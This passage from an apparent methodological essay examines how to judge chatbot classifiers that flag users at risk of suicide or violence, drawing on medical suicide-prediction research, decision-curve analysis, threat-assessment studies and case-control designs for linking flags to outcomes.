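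A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, so it would show the three thresholds in the table at precisions of 3.8, 0.8 and 0.05 percent, making the problem obvious. Many researchers have concluded that the area under this curve is the better summary when outcomes are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that as a general rule for comparing models. They also show that choosing models by this area can unduly favor improvements in groups where the outcome is more common. A company that chose this way might, for example, get a classifier that improved only for young men.

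*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for tasks where false detections must be limited, because even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false detections than correct ones. This doesn't really contradict McDermott and colleagues, who were asking how to choose between models. The 2026 paper also finds the precision-recall area unsuitable, because it is suited to setting a minimum sensitivity and then seeking the best precision, whereas someone with a limited tolerance for false alarms wants to fix the precision and then catch as many cases as possible.

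The area under either curve averages over thresholds that the company will never use. The measures that matter for a deployed classifier are its precision, its sensitivity and the number of people it flags at the threshold in use. The precision-recall curve is useful for showing how precision and sensitivity would have differed at neighbouring thresholds.

### When a low precision is good enough

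A precision of 0.8 percent may be acceptable if the response to each flag is mild. If the company shows each flagged person a helpline number, about 125 people see a message they didn't need for every one who did, and most of them will soon forget it. Calling the police about each flag would be harder to justify, because officers may then go to the homes of those 125 harmless people.

Let p be the risk without action, meaning the probability of the outcome if the company does nothing. Let H be the harm of intervening with someone who would have hurt nobody. Let B be the good that the intervention does, on average, when the person would otherwise have had the outcome, which is also what the company loses by missing that person. Acting is worthwhile when the expected good, p × B, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − p) × H. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

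act if p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a missed intervention is four times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for intervening is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10 percent and in effect regards missing a cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

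B should be less than the full harm of a killing or a suicide, because an intervention that rarely works does little good even when the prediction is right. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents some heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1 percent of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10 percent should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5 percent.

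Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a measure of a whole classifier in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They called it net benefit:

net benefit = (correct flags ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

Here n is the number of people scored and t is the action threshold. The last term converts false alarms into an equivalent number of correct flags. At a threshold of 20 percent it is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel one correct flag.

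The table below applies the formula to the invented service, using the same counts for each kind of response for simplicity. The exchange rates are also invented. For the helpline message, a missed case is 10,000 times as bad as a needless message, and for a notice to a trusted contact, it is 200 times as bad as a needless notice. For the police visit, suppose an attack is as bad as 200 needless visits but a visit prevents only one attack in 50, so a missed visit is four times as bad as a needless one. Results are per 100 million accounts, in units of the value of one correct flag with no false alarms.

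| Response | Action threshold | All flags, unread | Flags kept by independent reviewers | Flags kept by reviewers who share the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 0.01% | 790 | 600 | 600 |
| Notice to trusted contact | 0.5% | 300 | 595 | 580 |
| Police visit | 20% | −24,200 | 350 | −375 |

Human review makes things worse when the response is a helpline message, because it keeps the message from 200 people who needed it in order to spare others a trivial annoyance. It also delays a message that could be sent immediately. When the response is to alert a trusted contact, review nearly doubles the benefit. Sending the police to every flag would be a disaster. Sending them after review does good if the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, but does harm if the reviewers also mistake thrillers for real threats. The decision to involve the police therefore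 depends on how often reviewers repeat the classifier's mistakes, which the company may never have measured.

The threshold depends just as much on how often police visits prevent attacks. If a visit prevented one attack in four instead of one in 50, a missed visit would be 50 times as bad as a needless one, and the threshold would fall to 2 percent. Referral after review would then do good even with the shared errors, but sending the police to flags that no one has reviewed would still do harm.

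The company should judge each lowering of the threshold by the people it adds, because the average precision of the whole group can hide a much lower precision among them. Under the loose threshold, 0.05 percent of all flags are correct, which is five times the minimum precision for showing a helpline message. But moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds only 150 correct flags and 1.9 million false ones, or more than 12,000 false alarms for each extra case, and net benefit falls from 790 to 750.

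### What accuracy would pay for itself in medicine?

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) examined a similar decision in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. They simulated the lifetimes of American adults with a primary care doctor to estimate how accurate a prediction of suicide risk would have to be for follow-up to be worth the money. Each flagged patient had an assessment costing $76, followed by one of two interventions. Safety planning with follow-up telephone calls cost $96 and, according to earlier trials, reduced suicide attempts by 17 percent. A course of cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53 percent. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

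The calls needed a precision of only 0.8 percent for suicide attempts or 0.07 percent for deaths, while the therapy needed 1.7 percent for attempts or about 0.2 percent for deaths. At 95 percent specificity, the calls needed a sensitivity of 17 percent and the therapy needed 36 percent, but the uncertainty was wide, with a range of 7 to 37 percent for the calls. The researchers judged that several existing models were accurate enough to justify pilot projects.

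Precision that low has a precedent in medicine. American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes a threshold between 0.6 and 2 percent. Even without treatment, nearly all of those patients would have had no stroke that year, but few people consider their prescriptions false alarms.

The results also match the threshold formula. When Ross and colleagues halved the assumed average suicide risk in the population, the precision needed for the calls hardly changed, because the cost and effect of a call stayed the same. But the sensitivity needed to reach that precision doubled, from 17 to 34 percent. When they halved the assumed effect of the calls, the precision needed doubled to 1.6 percent.

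Applying the 0.8 percent to chatbots would be a mistake. The trials behind it mostly involved people who had come to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt, and Ross and colleagues had no evidence that the interventions work as well for outpatients flagged by a computer. They warned against using their results to justify large-scale adoption. A phone call from a clinic is also very different from a police visit. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a review of the field, reports an estimate from England that a tool for people with severe mental illness could save money and slightly improve health at an action threshold of 1 percent.

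In *Pokorny's complaint*, the psychiatrists Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue that risk assessment can't be a practical basis for interventions. They start from a 1983 study in which 96.3 percent of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides happened in the low-risk group. In their view, mental health services should instead try to give every patient an adequate standard of care.

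The false positives alone don't establish this, since many can be acceptable when an intervention is cheap and effective. The missed suicides are a better argument, because changing the threshold for action doesn't help people the assessment never picked out. A mild intervention, such as a helpline message, could be given to everyone, but a police visit could not. On the invented service, an unflagged user still has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being a future case. If showing the helpline message needlessly did less than one 500,000th of the harm of failing to show it to a future case, the company should show it to everyone and wouldn't need a classifier for that purpose.

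### The price of a false report

To use the net-benefit formula, someone has to state how many needless interventions they would accept to avoid one missed case. Doctors can ask patients this about biopsies, but it is much harder to settle for police referrals. OpenAI has described its bar for referral as "credible and imminent planning", without attaching a probability. Two reviewers could accept that wording even if one took it to mean a 5 percent risk and the other a 50 percent risk.

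The harms are also hard to list, let alone quantify. OpenAI has warned that "overenforcement" can upset young users and their relatives, and has named privacy as another worry, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. A police visit can frighten a family, reveal a private illness to the neighbours or, at worst, end in violence. Some of the harm may fall on people who are never flagged. If users hear that the chatbot's owner reports people, those who most need to talk about suicidal thoughts may stop, and the formula doesn't count them. It also assumes that the thousandth false alarm does as much harm as the first. The review of suicide tools warns of "alarm fatigue", in which staff who see too many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones.

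People can disagree about how many times worse a missed case is than a needless intervention and still agree on which flags to act on. Acting on a group of flags does good overall when that ratio is higher than the number of false alarms per correct flag. For unread flags on the invented service, that number is 125. For reviewed flags, it is 1.7 if errors are independent and 6.5 if they are shared. So two people who put the ratio at 10 and at 100 should agree that police ought to see reviewed flags and never unread ones. Decision curves are used to find this kind of agreement. They plot net benefit across a range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose, and if one policy is best across the whole range, nobody has to settle the exact ratio.

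A curve for the whole population can still hide differences in how often each group is falsely flagged. Pollanen examined COMPAS, a risk tool used on defendants, in data from Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not go on to violent reoffending, it had labelled 14.2 percent of Black defendants as high risk for violence, compared with 4.9 percent of white defendants. This may be partly because heavier policing gives harmless people longer records. In a worked example, Pollanen gives two groups the same rate of violence and the same sensitivity, but makes risk markers more common among harmless people in the more policed group. Precision is 64 percent in the less policed group and 11 percent in the more policed one.

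Psychiatric News (2021) reported research by Coley and colleagues suggesting that models that predict suicide may be less accurate for Black and for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The researchers pointed out that the records of people with poorer access to care may be less useful for prediction.

A chatbot classifier could go wrong in a similar way even if it uses neither arrests nor medical records. Suppose teenagers in one community joke about killing each other far more often than teenagers in another, but are no more violent. If both communities have the invented base rate, and the classifier is equally sensitive in both but flags 0.15 percent of harmless people in the first and 0.05 percent in the second, its precision is 0.5 percent in the first and 1.6 percent in the second. The harm of each false report may also differ, because a police visit is more dangerous for some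 families than for others. An evaluator should therefore calculate net benefit separately for each group that is large enough, weighting false reports by a level of harm that people in that group would recognise.

Pollanen opposes collecting more intrusive data to make the predictions more accurate, and instead proposes stating in plain language, in risk reports for judges, how often the label is right. For a typical pretrial tool, that would be about one time in nine. A company could put a similar sentence on a referral. With the shared errors in the example, officers would read that about one in every eight people referred this way would go on to do serious harm, which might change how they approach the person.

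## What has medicine learned from trying to predict suicide?

Hospitals can identify their patients and keep years of records about them, and in many places researchers can look up which patients later died and how. Researchers have therefore been able to check suicide predictions against real deaths for decades. The invented chatbot classifier had a likelihood ratio of 800, but the pooled likelihood ratios for real suicide models are below 10.

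### From warning signs to scores

Researchers first looked for individual warning signs. In 2017, Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies that had followed people over time, covering 16 types of risk factor, including psychiatric diagnoses, personality, past suicide attempts and biological markers. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) report in *Suicide risk assessment* that any one factor predicted attempts and deaths only marginally better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in 50 years.

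A warning sign can be linked to suicide and still predict it poorly. In one study that Teismann and colleagues describe, more than 80,000 people answered a depression questionnaire that asked how often they had recently thought of being dead or of hurting themselves. Over the next four years, about 1 in 3,000 of those who answered "not at all" died by suicide, compared with 10 in 3,000 of those who had such thoughts almost every day. The risk was ten times as high in the second group, but 99.7 percent of that group did not die by suicide during those four years.

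Therapists don't rely on just one or two factors, so combining several is a fairer test. In 2016, Large and colleagues pooled 37 studies of psychiatric patients, each of which used at least two pieces of information to identify a high-risk group. Over an average of about five years, 5.5 percent of the high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9 percent of the others. But the high-risk group included only 56 percent of the patients who died by suicide. With that sensitivity and a specificity of 79 percent, the likelihood ratio was only 2.7.

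*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 computer models meant to improve prediction by drawing on health records, from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most scored at least 0.80 for overall accuracy, but for deaths by suicide most had a precision of 1 percent or less. The review concluded that the models' accuracy in predicting a future event was "near 0" and that health systems should not use them yet. "Near 0" refers to the models' precision, not their ability to identify people with an above-average risk.

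### One model in detail

Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, built such a model from the records of seven American health systems to estimate how likely a patient was to attempt suicide, or die by it, in the 90 days after a visit. Their sample included almost 3 million patients aged 13 or older, who made about 10.3 million visits to mental health specialists and 9.7 million primary care visits with a recorded mental health diagnosis between 2009 and mid-2015.

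The researchers started with 313 possible predictors, some of them combinations of others, from up to five years of records before the visit. These included age, diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays, earlier suicide attempts and answers to the depression questionnaire. They used a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, many of them to zero. For suicide attempts after a specialist visit, 94 predictors remained. The strongest were earlier attempts, mental health and substance-use diagnoses, emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, and frequent thoughts of self-harm. The researchers built the model on a random 65 percent of visits and tested it on the other 35 percent. They used injury codes and death certificates to identify the outcomes, which were 24,133 probable attempts and 1,240 deaths.

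There were separate versions for attempts and deaths and for the two kinds of visit, and the area under the ROC curve was between 0.83 and 0.86 for all four. For visits to mental health specialists, the results at different thresholds were:

| Visits flagged | Sensitivity, attempts | Precision, attempts | Sensitivity, deaths | Precision, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 16.8% | 10.4% | 23.1% | 0.62% |
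| Top 5% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 48.1% | 0.26% |
| Top 10% | 58.3% | 3.6% | 64.3% | 0.17% |
| Top 25% | 79.2% | 2.0% | 80.4% | 0.08% |
| Top 50% | 92.1% | 1.1% | 94.0% | 0.05% |

The lower-scoring half of visits came before only 8 percent of the attempts and 6 percent of the deaths, so the scores clearly contain information. At the 5 percent threshold, roughly one flag in 19 was followed by an attempt, but only one in 385 was followed by a death. The likelihood ratio for deaths at that threshold was about 10. On the invented chatbot service, where one person in 100,000 is a future case, the same ratio would make about one flag in 10,000 correct.

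Simon and colleagues argue that a precision of 5.4 percent for suicide attempts is at least as good as that of widely accepted tools for predicting strokes and heart disease. Those tools also often predict events over many years, which makes high precision easier to reach than it is over 90 days.

These figures count visits rather than people, so patients who came often have more influence on them. The 1,240 deaths appear in the data as 3,684 visits followed by a death. The researchers also split the visits at random, so the same patient could appear in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. This makes the test easier than one on patients the model had never seen.

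The records also left out attempts for which nobody sought care, and medical examiners may fail to identify up to a quarter of suicides. The records had no information on job loss, bereavement or the end of a relationship. According to the researchers, between a third and a half of people who attempt suicide or die by it have had no recent mental health treatment or diagnosis, so the model would never have scored them.

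### Many models, few outside tests

The most thorough survey of these models is *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025). They looked for every statistical model of suicide or self-harm published up to November 2021. They searched again in October 2024, but only for new tests of models they had already found, so the review omits models first published in 2022 or later.

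They found 167 models and 29 external validations, which are tests of a model on people whose data was not used to build it, usually people from another place or period. Only 14 of the 167 models had been externally validated. Outsiders could not have tested 139 of them, because the publications did not contain enough information to calculate anyone's risk.

The models that did get tested ranked people fairly well. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.82 in the studies that built models and 0.81 in external validations. The two medians come from different sets of models, and researchers may have chosen the more promising ones to test, so the small difference doesn't show that models rank new patients almost as well as the patients they were built on. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that models in other areas of medicine, including heart and lung disease, perform similarly. They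 think pessimism about predicting suicide contradicts the evidence.

But ranking people correctly isn't enough when the decision to act depends on a risk threshold. If a hospital offers extra appointments to patients with a risk above 1 percent, and patients whose predicted risk is 1 percent really have a risk of 0.3 percent, the hospital will offer appointments to many patients it didn't mean to include. Researchers had assessed calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, for only 15 of the 167 models during development, and in nine of the 29 external validations.

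The reviewers also used a standard checklist to judge whether flaws in each study could have distorted its results. They rated the risk of bias as high for all 167 models and for 27 of the 29 validations. In 92 percent of cases the researchers had evaluated performance incompletely or wrongly, usually by neglecting calibration. In 77 percent too few people had the outcome, and in 66 percent there were problems with missing data. The typical model was built on data that included 137 people who had harmed themselves or died.

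A chatbot company could easily make some of the same mistakes. One comes from trying to correct for rarity. If suicides are one case in 1,000, a researcher may train the model on a sample in which they are half, to give it more to learn from. The model then greatly overestimates everyone's risk and, according to the reviewers, gets no better at telling people who will die by suicide from people who won't. Developers corrected for rarity in ways like this in 41 models, and adjusted only one of them back to the true rate afterwards.

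Another mistake is to count time backwards from the event. One team took the date of each patient's first suicide attempt and tested how well the records from before that date predicted it. For patients who never attempted suicide, they counted back from the last visit. This can produce impressive results, but no doctor can use the model, because nobody knows at the time whether an attempt is 30 days away. A company would make the same mistake if it compared known attackers' chats up to the day before each attack with a random day in other people's chats. A usable test has to start from a moment the company could have recognised at the time, such as the flag, and count forward.

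Five models had adequate ranking and calibration in external validation. Four are the versions by Simon and colleagues. The fifth is OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness. The only two validations with a low risk of bias were of OxMIS. Seena Fazel is the senior author of both the review and a 2026 update of OxMIS, so it would be good for somebody else to repeat the assessment.

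Even these five can overestimate risk at the highest scores. When other researchers tested Simon's two models for suicide deaths, the predicted risk among the top 0.5 percent of scores was two to four times the actual risk. A company with very few reviewers would be working with scores in that range.

### Moving a model to new people

Two validations from late 2026 show how much a model's performance can change when it is used in another country. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool built on Swedish registers on 16,130 people who had come to a hospital in Oxford after harming themselves. The model ranked them somewhat less well than it had ranked Swedes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 compared with 0.77. Its predicted risks were far too high, implying about 186 suicides within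 a year when there were 106.

The model overestimated the English patients' risk partly because fewer of them died than of the Swedish patients. One of the 11 predictors, recent psychiatric medication, was also missing from the Oxford data, so the researchers gave every patient the Swedish average. After they adjusted the model to the English data, predicted and actual deaths matched exactly, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the adjustment used the same patients. The researchers needed the 106 deaths to discover that the original predicted risks were nearly twice as high as they should have been.

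Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026), in *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, split OxMIS into one model for schizophrenia and related disorders and another for bipolar disorder. They built both in Sweden and tested them on more than 80,000 patients in Finland. Calibration was generally good, although the schizophrenia model overestimated risk somewhat. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77 for bipolar disorder and 0.68 for schizophrenia, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

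A suicide risk model's performance can change as much between clinics as between countries. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran a model live on 77,973 patients and checked for suicide attempts over the following 30 days. The model did well in non-psychiatric settings, but not equally well everywhere, and they advise recalibrating such a model before using it somewhere new.

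### Do words add anything?

These models all rely mainly on codes and dates, whereas a chatbot company has text. The nearest medical equivalent is clinicians' notes about their patients, which so far have improved predictions less than one might hope.

Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, studied 4,584 American veterans who died by suicide. They matched each one with up to five living veterans who attended the same facility and had a similar score from the risk model already used by the veterans' health service. They discarded clinical notes from the six days before the death, in case those described the crisis. Language models then turned the remaining notes into numbers, which another program used to predict which veterans had died by suicide.

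The best area under the ROC curve was 0.644 from notes alone and 0.748 once the researchers added the ordinary coded records. These figures can't be compared with Simon's 0.86, because the veterans in each comparison already had similar risk scores. The test therefore measured what the notes add to an existing model, which is a harder task. The researchers also used small language models without further training, so newer ones may do better.

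Other studies of veterans found similar results. *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans* reports that adding social and behavioural circumstances, which software extracted from the notes, raised the area under the ROC curve for suicide within 180 days from 83.6 to 84.3 percent. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* also reports little improvement, and suggests this is because the diagnosis codes already reflect many of the conditions that such circumstances lead to. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, which used more than 25 million visits, found that more elaborate modelling did not help either.

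Some studies of clinical notes don't check their systems against outcomes. Biscoe, Leightley and Murphy (2025), in *Developing a Tool for Identifying Clinical Risk From Free-Text Clinical Records*, trained a system on 20,342 notes from a British veterans' charity, but compared it with clinicians' ratings of risk, which are only a proxy label.

People's own writing may be better evidence than a doctor's notes about them. The closest study to a chatbot's situation is Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*. The study used software on teenagers' phones to collect more than 6 million entries they had typed, including private messages and web searches. A list of suicide-related words and phrases, adapted to teenage slang, found 86 percent of the entries that human readers considered suicide-related,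 with a precision of 57 percent. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, found the same share with a precision of 36 percent.

The researchers then read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one group of teenagers. About half were about suicide. Of that half, they estimated that 20 percent were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5 percent were sincere statements about the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. So roughly one flag in 13 was what the list was meant to find.

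The odds of typing a flagged entry were about a third higher for teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than for those without one. This association is weak and concerns only past thoughts and behaviour. Bloom and colleagues did not test whether the flagged words preceded later attempts, so even this study leaves open how well a person's own words predict what they will do.

### Should anyone use the scores?

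Researchers agree more about the accuracy figures than about what to do with them. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the critics' main review, covers 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of self-harm. Pooled likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, close to the 10 implied by Simon's figures for deaths. Specificity was between 91 and 95 percent, and sensitivity between 45 and 82 percent.

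Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older questionnaires, and too inaccurate to screen people or decide who should get treatment first. They also write that the algorithms miss more than half of future cases, which matches the low end of the sensitivity range they report but not the high end.

Their own calculations make a single verdict hard to accept. With a likelihood ratio of 10, precision would be 0.1 percent for suicide within a year in the general population, 17 percent for suicide in the year after a hospital stay for self-harm, and 66 percent for further self-harm among the same patients. Whether 66 percent is too low surely depends on what the hospital would do with the flag.

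The critics' stronger argument is that a risk label can harm the patient. Teismann and colleagues warn that people labelled low-risk may get little follow-up, although many of those who die by suicide will have had that label. About 95 percent of people labelled high-risk will not die by suicide, yet they may lose freedom of movement or have treatment for trauma postponed. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, similarly tells clinicians not to sort people who have self-harmed into low, medium and high risk, either to predict what they will do or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home.

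The critics would base care on each patient's needs rather than on a prediction. Spittal and colleagues want everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm to have their needs assessed, and to receive treatment for whatever can be changed and aftercare that has been shown to work. Another proposal is to respond to how severe someone's suicidal thoughts and plans are now, without a forecast, much as a doctor takes chest pain seriously before knowing its cause.

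Defenders of the models reply that NICE relied on very little evidence. According to Seyedsalehi and colleagues, the review behind its recommendation included only two studies. They also note that services with limited resources have to decide who gets more help, and that without a model they depend on clinicians' subjective judgement. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* adds that much of the criticism is aimed at sorting people into high and low risk, and that a model can give a probability instead.

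Clinicians' unaided judgement looks poor. Woodford and colleagues pooled studies in which clinicians predicted which of their patients would harm themselves after leaving hospital. Clinicians had rated 70 percent of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk, and about 80 percent of the patients they rated as high-risk did not harm themselves. Teismann and colleagues, who report these figures, take them as a reason to give up individual prediction, but the figures could equally be a reason to prefer a model. To find out which predicts better, researchers would have to test clinicians and a model on the same patients and compare both sets of predictions with what happened, since figures from different hospitals and for different outcomes can't show this.

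In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Teismann and colleagues accept that models may help to identify groups for preventive help or to distribute resources. Yu and colleagues want doctors to use their models, but suggest using them for more frequent follow-up and better safety planning, and found a net benefit only at lower risk thresholds. Neither position supports sending the police to someone because of a score with a likelihood ratio of 10.

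The critics' alternative is also harder for a chatbot company to adopt. A hospital can assess the needs of every patient who arrives after an overdose, but a company can't do that for 100 million users, so it has to rank them somehow.

Tools for predicting violence seem no more accurate than those for predicting suicide. Pollanen estimated likelihood ratios between 2 and 6 for American pretrial tools, which are below the pooled figures for suicide models, though the outcomes differ. The pretrial tools also rely heavily on criminal records, which a chatbot company usually doesn't have.

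### What carries over to chatbots

A company that has not measured its classifier against real events should assume a likelihood ratio closer to 10 than to 800. Users' own words may be stronger evidence than diagnosis codes, but researchers also had good reasons to expect clinical notes to help a lot, and the notes added little.

Calibration will also drift for a company, probably faster than for a hospital. The Oxford patients differed from the Swedish patients in how many died and in what their records contained. A chatbot's users change whenever the company enters a new country or admits younger teenagers, and a new version of the chatbot may change how people talk to it. A score that corresponded to a 1 percent risk in spring could correspond to a 0.5 percent risk by autumn. The company would need data on new outcomes to notice the change, because the scores might look the same.

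The time horizon is a greater problem for a company that refers only "imminent" cases. Teismann and colleagues calculated how many false alarms there would be for each correct prediction of suicide if clinicians applied the accuracy found by Large and colleagues to patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. There would be about 77 over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a single day. They assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every horizon, which may underestimate the accuracy of a system that reads today's messages. Someone who writes that they have the pills in front of them is giving information about tonight that a five-year medical history doesn't contain.

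That is the main advantage a company has. Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours, and a clinic sees the patient once a fortnight, but the patient may write to a chatbot at three in the morning. People whom hospitals overlook may also write to one. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that 83 percent of Americans who died by suicide had received some health care in the year before, but half had no mental health diagnosis. According to Teismann and colleagues, between 50 and 60 percent of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour never tell anyone. Some of them may tell a chatbot, but nobody can assume that they do. In surveys, between 11 and 17 percent of people who had attempted suicide said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand, in which case they would have had nothing to write about.

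However, the company lacks most of what makes the hospital models work. Those models' strongest predictors are earlier attempts, diagnoses and psychiatric admissions. A user may mention these, but the company can't check them. Hospital models also benefit from a higher base rate of suicide, because they score people already in care.

A chatbot company also lacks the outcomes, and it may have only an email address with which to look for them. Simon and colleagues needed almost 3 million patients to find 1,240 deaths. They also needed the patients' names from the health systems, insurance claims that recorded treatment elsewhere, and death records from the states.

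## How can a flag be matched to what the person later did?

Linkage means matching an account to a record of a later event, such as a death certificate. It relies on details that appear in both, such as a name or birth date, but a chatbot company may never have checked a user's details against an identity document.

An evaluator can link accounts to later events in either direction. In forward linkage, the evaluator starts from accounts the classifier has scored and looks for later events. In backward linkage, the evaluator starts from people known to have attacked someone or died by suicide and looks for their accounts.

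The invented service has 1,000 future cases. An evaluator who follows all 100,800 flagged people for a year will find 800 of those cases. That measures precision but misses the 200 cases the classifier did not flag. Following a random sample of unflagged people as well would hardly help, because only about one in 500,000 of them has the outcome. A sample of a million would contain about two cases.

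Suppose the evaluator works backwards from coroners' records and news reports. They identify 200 of the 1,000 cases, locate the accounts, and find that the classifier flagged 160 of them before the event. Sensitivity is therefore about 80 percent. But the evaluator can't calculate precision, because the sample includes only people who had the outcome. They would have found the same 160 out of 200 even if the classifier had also flagged half the harmless people on the service.

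### What attackers disclosed beforehand

American law enforcement agencies have for many years worked backwards from attackers, looking for warnings of any kind. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI report, examined the police files on 63 people who carried out shootings between 2000 and 2013. It found that 56 percent had "leaked" their intent, meaning they had revealed to a third party, deliberately or not, thoughts or plans that might signal violence. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had done so.

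Most of the warnings were spoken. Sixty of the 63 shooters had said something aloud that concerned other people, but only ten had shown concerning behaviour online. Of the 40 with a particular target, 22 had threatened or confronted that target beforehand, only three of them in writing or electronically.

The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks by 180 people between 2016 and 2020, each of which hurt or killed at least three people. Three-quarters of the attackers had behaved or communicated in ways that caused concern, and nearly a quarter had posted or sent something concerning online. Many had made threats, but few of those who threatened their eventual target specified where or when they would attack.

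The low figures for online warnings suggest that a company that sees only text would miss many attackers, but nearly all of these attacks happened before chatbots were widely used. The figures also depend largely on what other people noticed or investigators later found, and someone might tell a chatbot things they would hide from a friend.

The figures may also be too high. Silver and colleagues started with 160 shootings and kept only those that weren't spontaneous and for which the police had detailed files on the shooter's background. Such files partly record what family and colleagues noticed, so this choice probably favoured shooters who had given more warning. The researchers also knew that everyone they studied had gone on to shoot people, and they acknowledge that facts can look more significant in retrospect.

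Neither study has a comparison group of people who attacked nobody, which is the greatest limitation for judging a classifier. Suppose one person in a million carries out such an attack in a year, and 56 percent of attackers leak their intent. If one harmless person in 1,000 says something that year that would count as leakage, about one leaker in 1,800 is a future attacker. If one harmless person in 20 does, about one leaker in 89,000 is. The FBI's 56 percent is compatible with either rate of harmless leakage. The U.S. Secret Service accepts that most people who show these behaviours will never attack anyone, and recommends using the behaviours to decide whom to assess and help, not to predict who will become violent.

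OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge case has the same limitation. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, and that under the new criteria it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The Secret Service's findings support the change, since so few attackers named a time or place. But the people who applied the new criteria to this account already knew what its owner had done. The account is also only one case, and a rule that referred everyone who discussed shooting people might catch it too.

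To learn how many harmless people it would refer to the police under the new rule, OpenAI could take every account its reviewers considered in June 2025, hide what happened later, and apply the old and new criteria to each. Readers can't work this out from the number of referrals OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026, because OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo points out.

### Adding a comparison group

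A case-control study keeps the 200 known cases and adds a random sample of users who did not have the outcome, called controls. Suppose the classifier flagged 160 of the cases and 200 of 200,000 controls. In this sample, 160 of 360 flags are correct, or 44 percent. That share depends on how many controls the evaluator chose to draw, so it isn't the classifier's precision. With two million controls flagged at the same rate, it would be about 7 percent.

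To estimate the real precision, the evaluator has to weight each person by the number of users they represent. Each control represents about 500 harmless users, and each known case represents five future cases. That gives 800 correct flags and about 100,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.8 percent. The evaluator also needs the total number of cases among users, which may have to be estimated from national statistics. If there were really 2,000 cases, the precision would be about twice as high.

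The controls have to be ordinary users of the same service. If a company matched controls to cases by risk score, as the study of veterans' clinical notes did, the controls would be riskier than ordinary users and the false-positive rate would look too high.

The evaluator should also give the classifier the same opportunity to flag cases and controls. They can assign each control the date of one case's attack or suicide, then look for flags on both people in the same period before that date. They should use the flags the system raised at the time, because rerunning today's classifier on old chats would be an easier test if its developers had since used the famous cases to improve it.

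A case-cohort study selects the comparison group before anyone knows who will have the outcome. On 1 January, the company might select 200,000 accounts at random, whether or not they have been flagged. Over the year, it would add every case discovered anywhere on the service. About two of the 200,000 account holders would become cases themselves, and the calculation can allow for that.

The same random group can serve as the comparison group for attacks, suicides and threats. Because the company chooses it at the start, nobody can later pick a group that makes the results look good. The company would still have to keep a brief record of every account's scores, since it can't know in advance which ones it will need.

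Neither design corrects a biased selection of cases. If the 200 known attackers are mainly people who wrote openly about their plans, the estimated sensitivity will be too high, however carefully the evaluator chooses the controls.

### Where the outcomes come from

Every source of outcomes contains more of some cases than others:

| Source | What it can establish | Cases it over-represents |
|---|---|---|
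| Death registers | That someone died, when, and the recorded cause | Suicide attempts by methods that usually kill, and suicides that left clear evidence |
| Court records | Charges and verdicts | Attackers who survived and whom the police caught, especially in heavily policed areas |
| Police feedback | What officers found after a referral | People the company had already flagged, and visits that led to an arrest |
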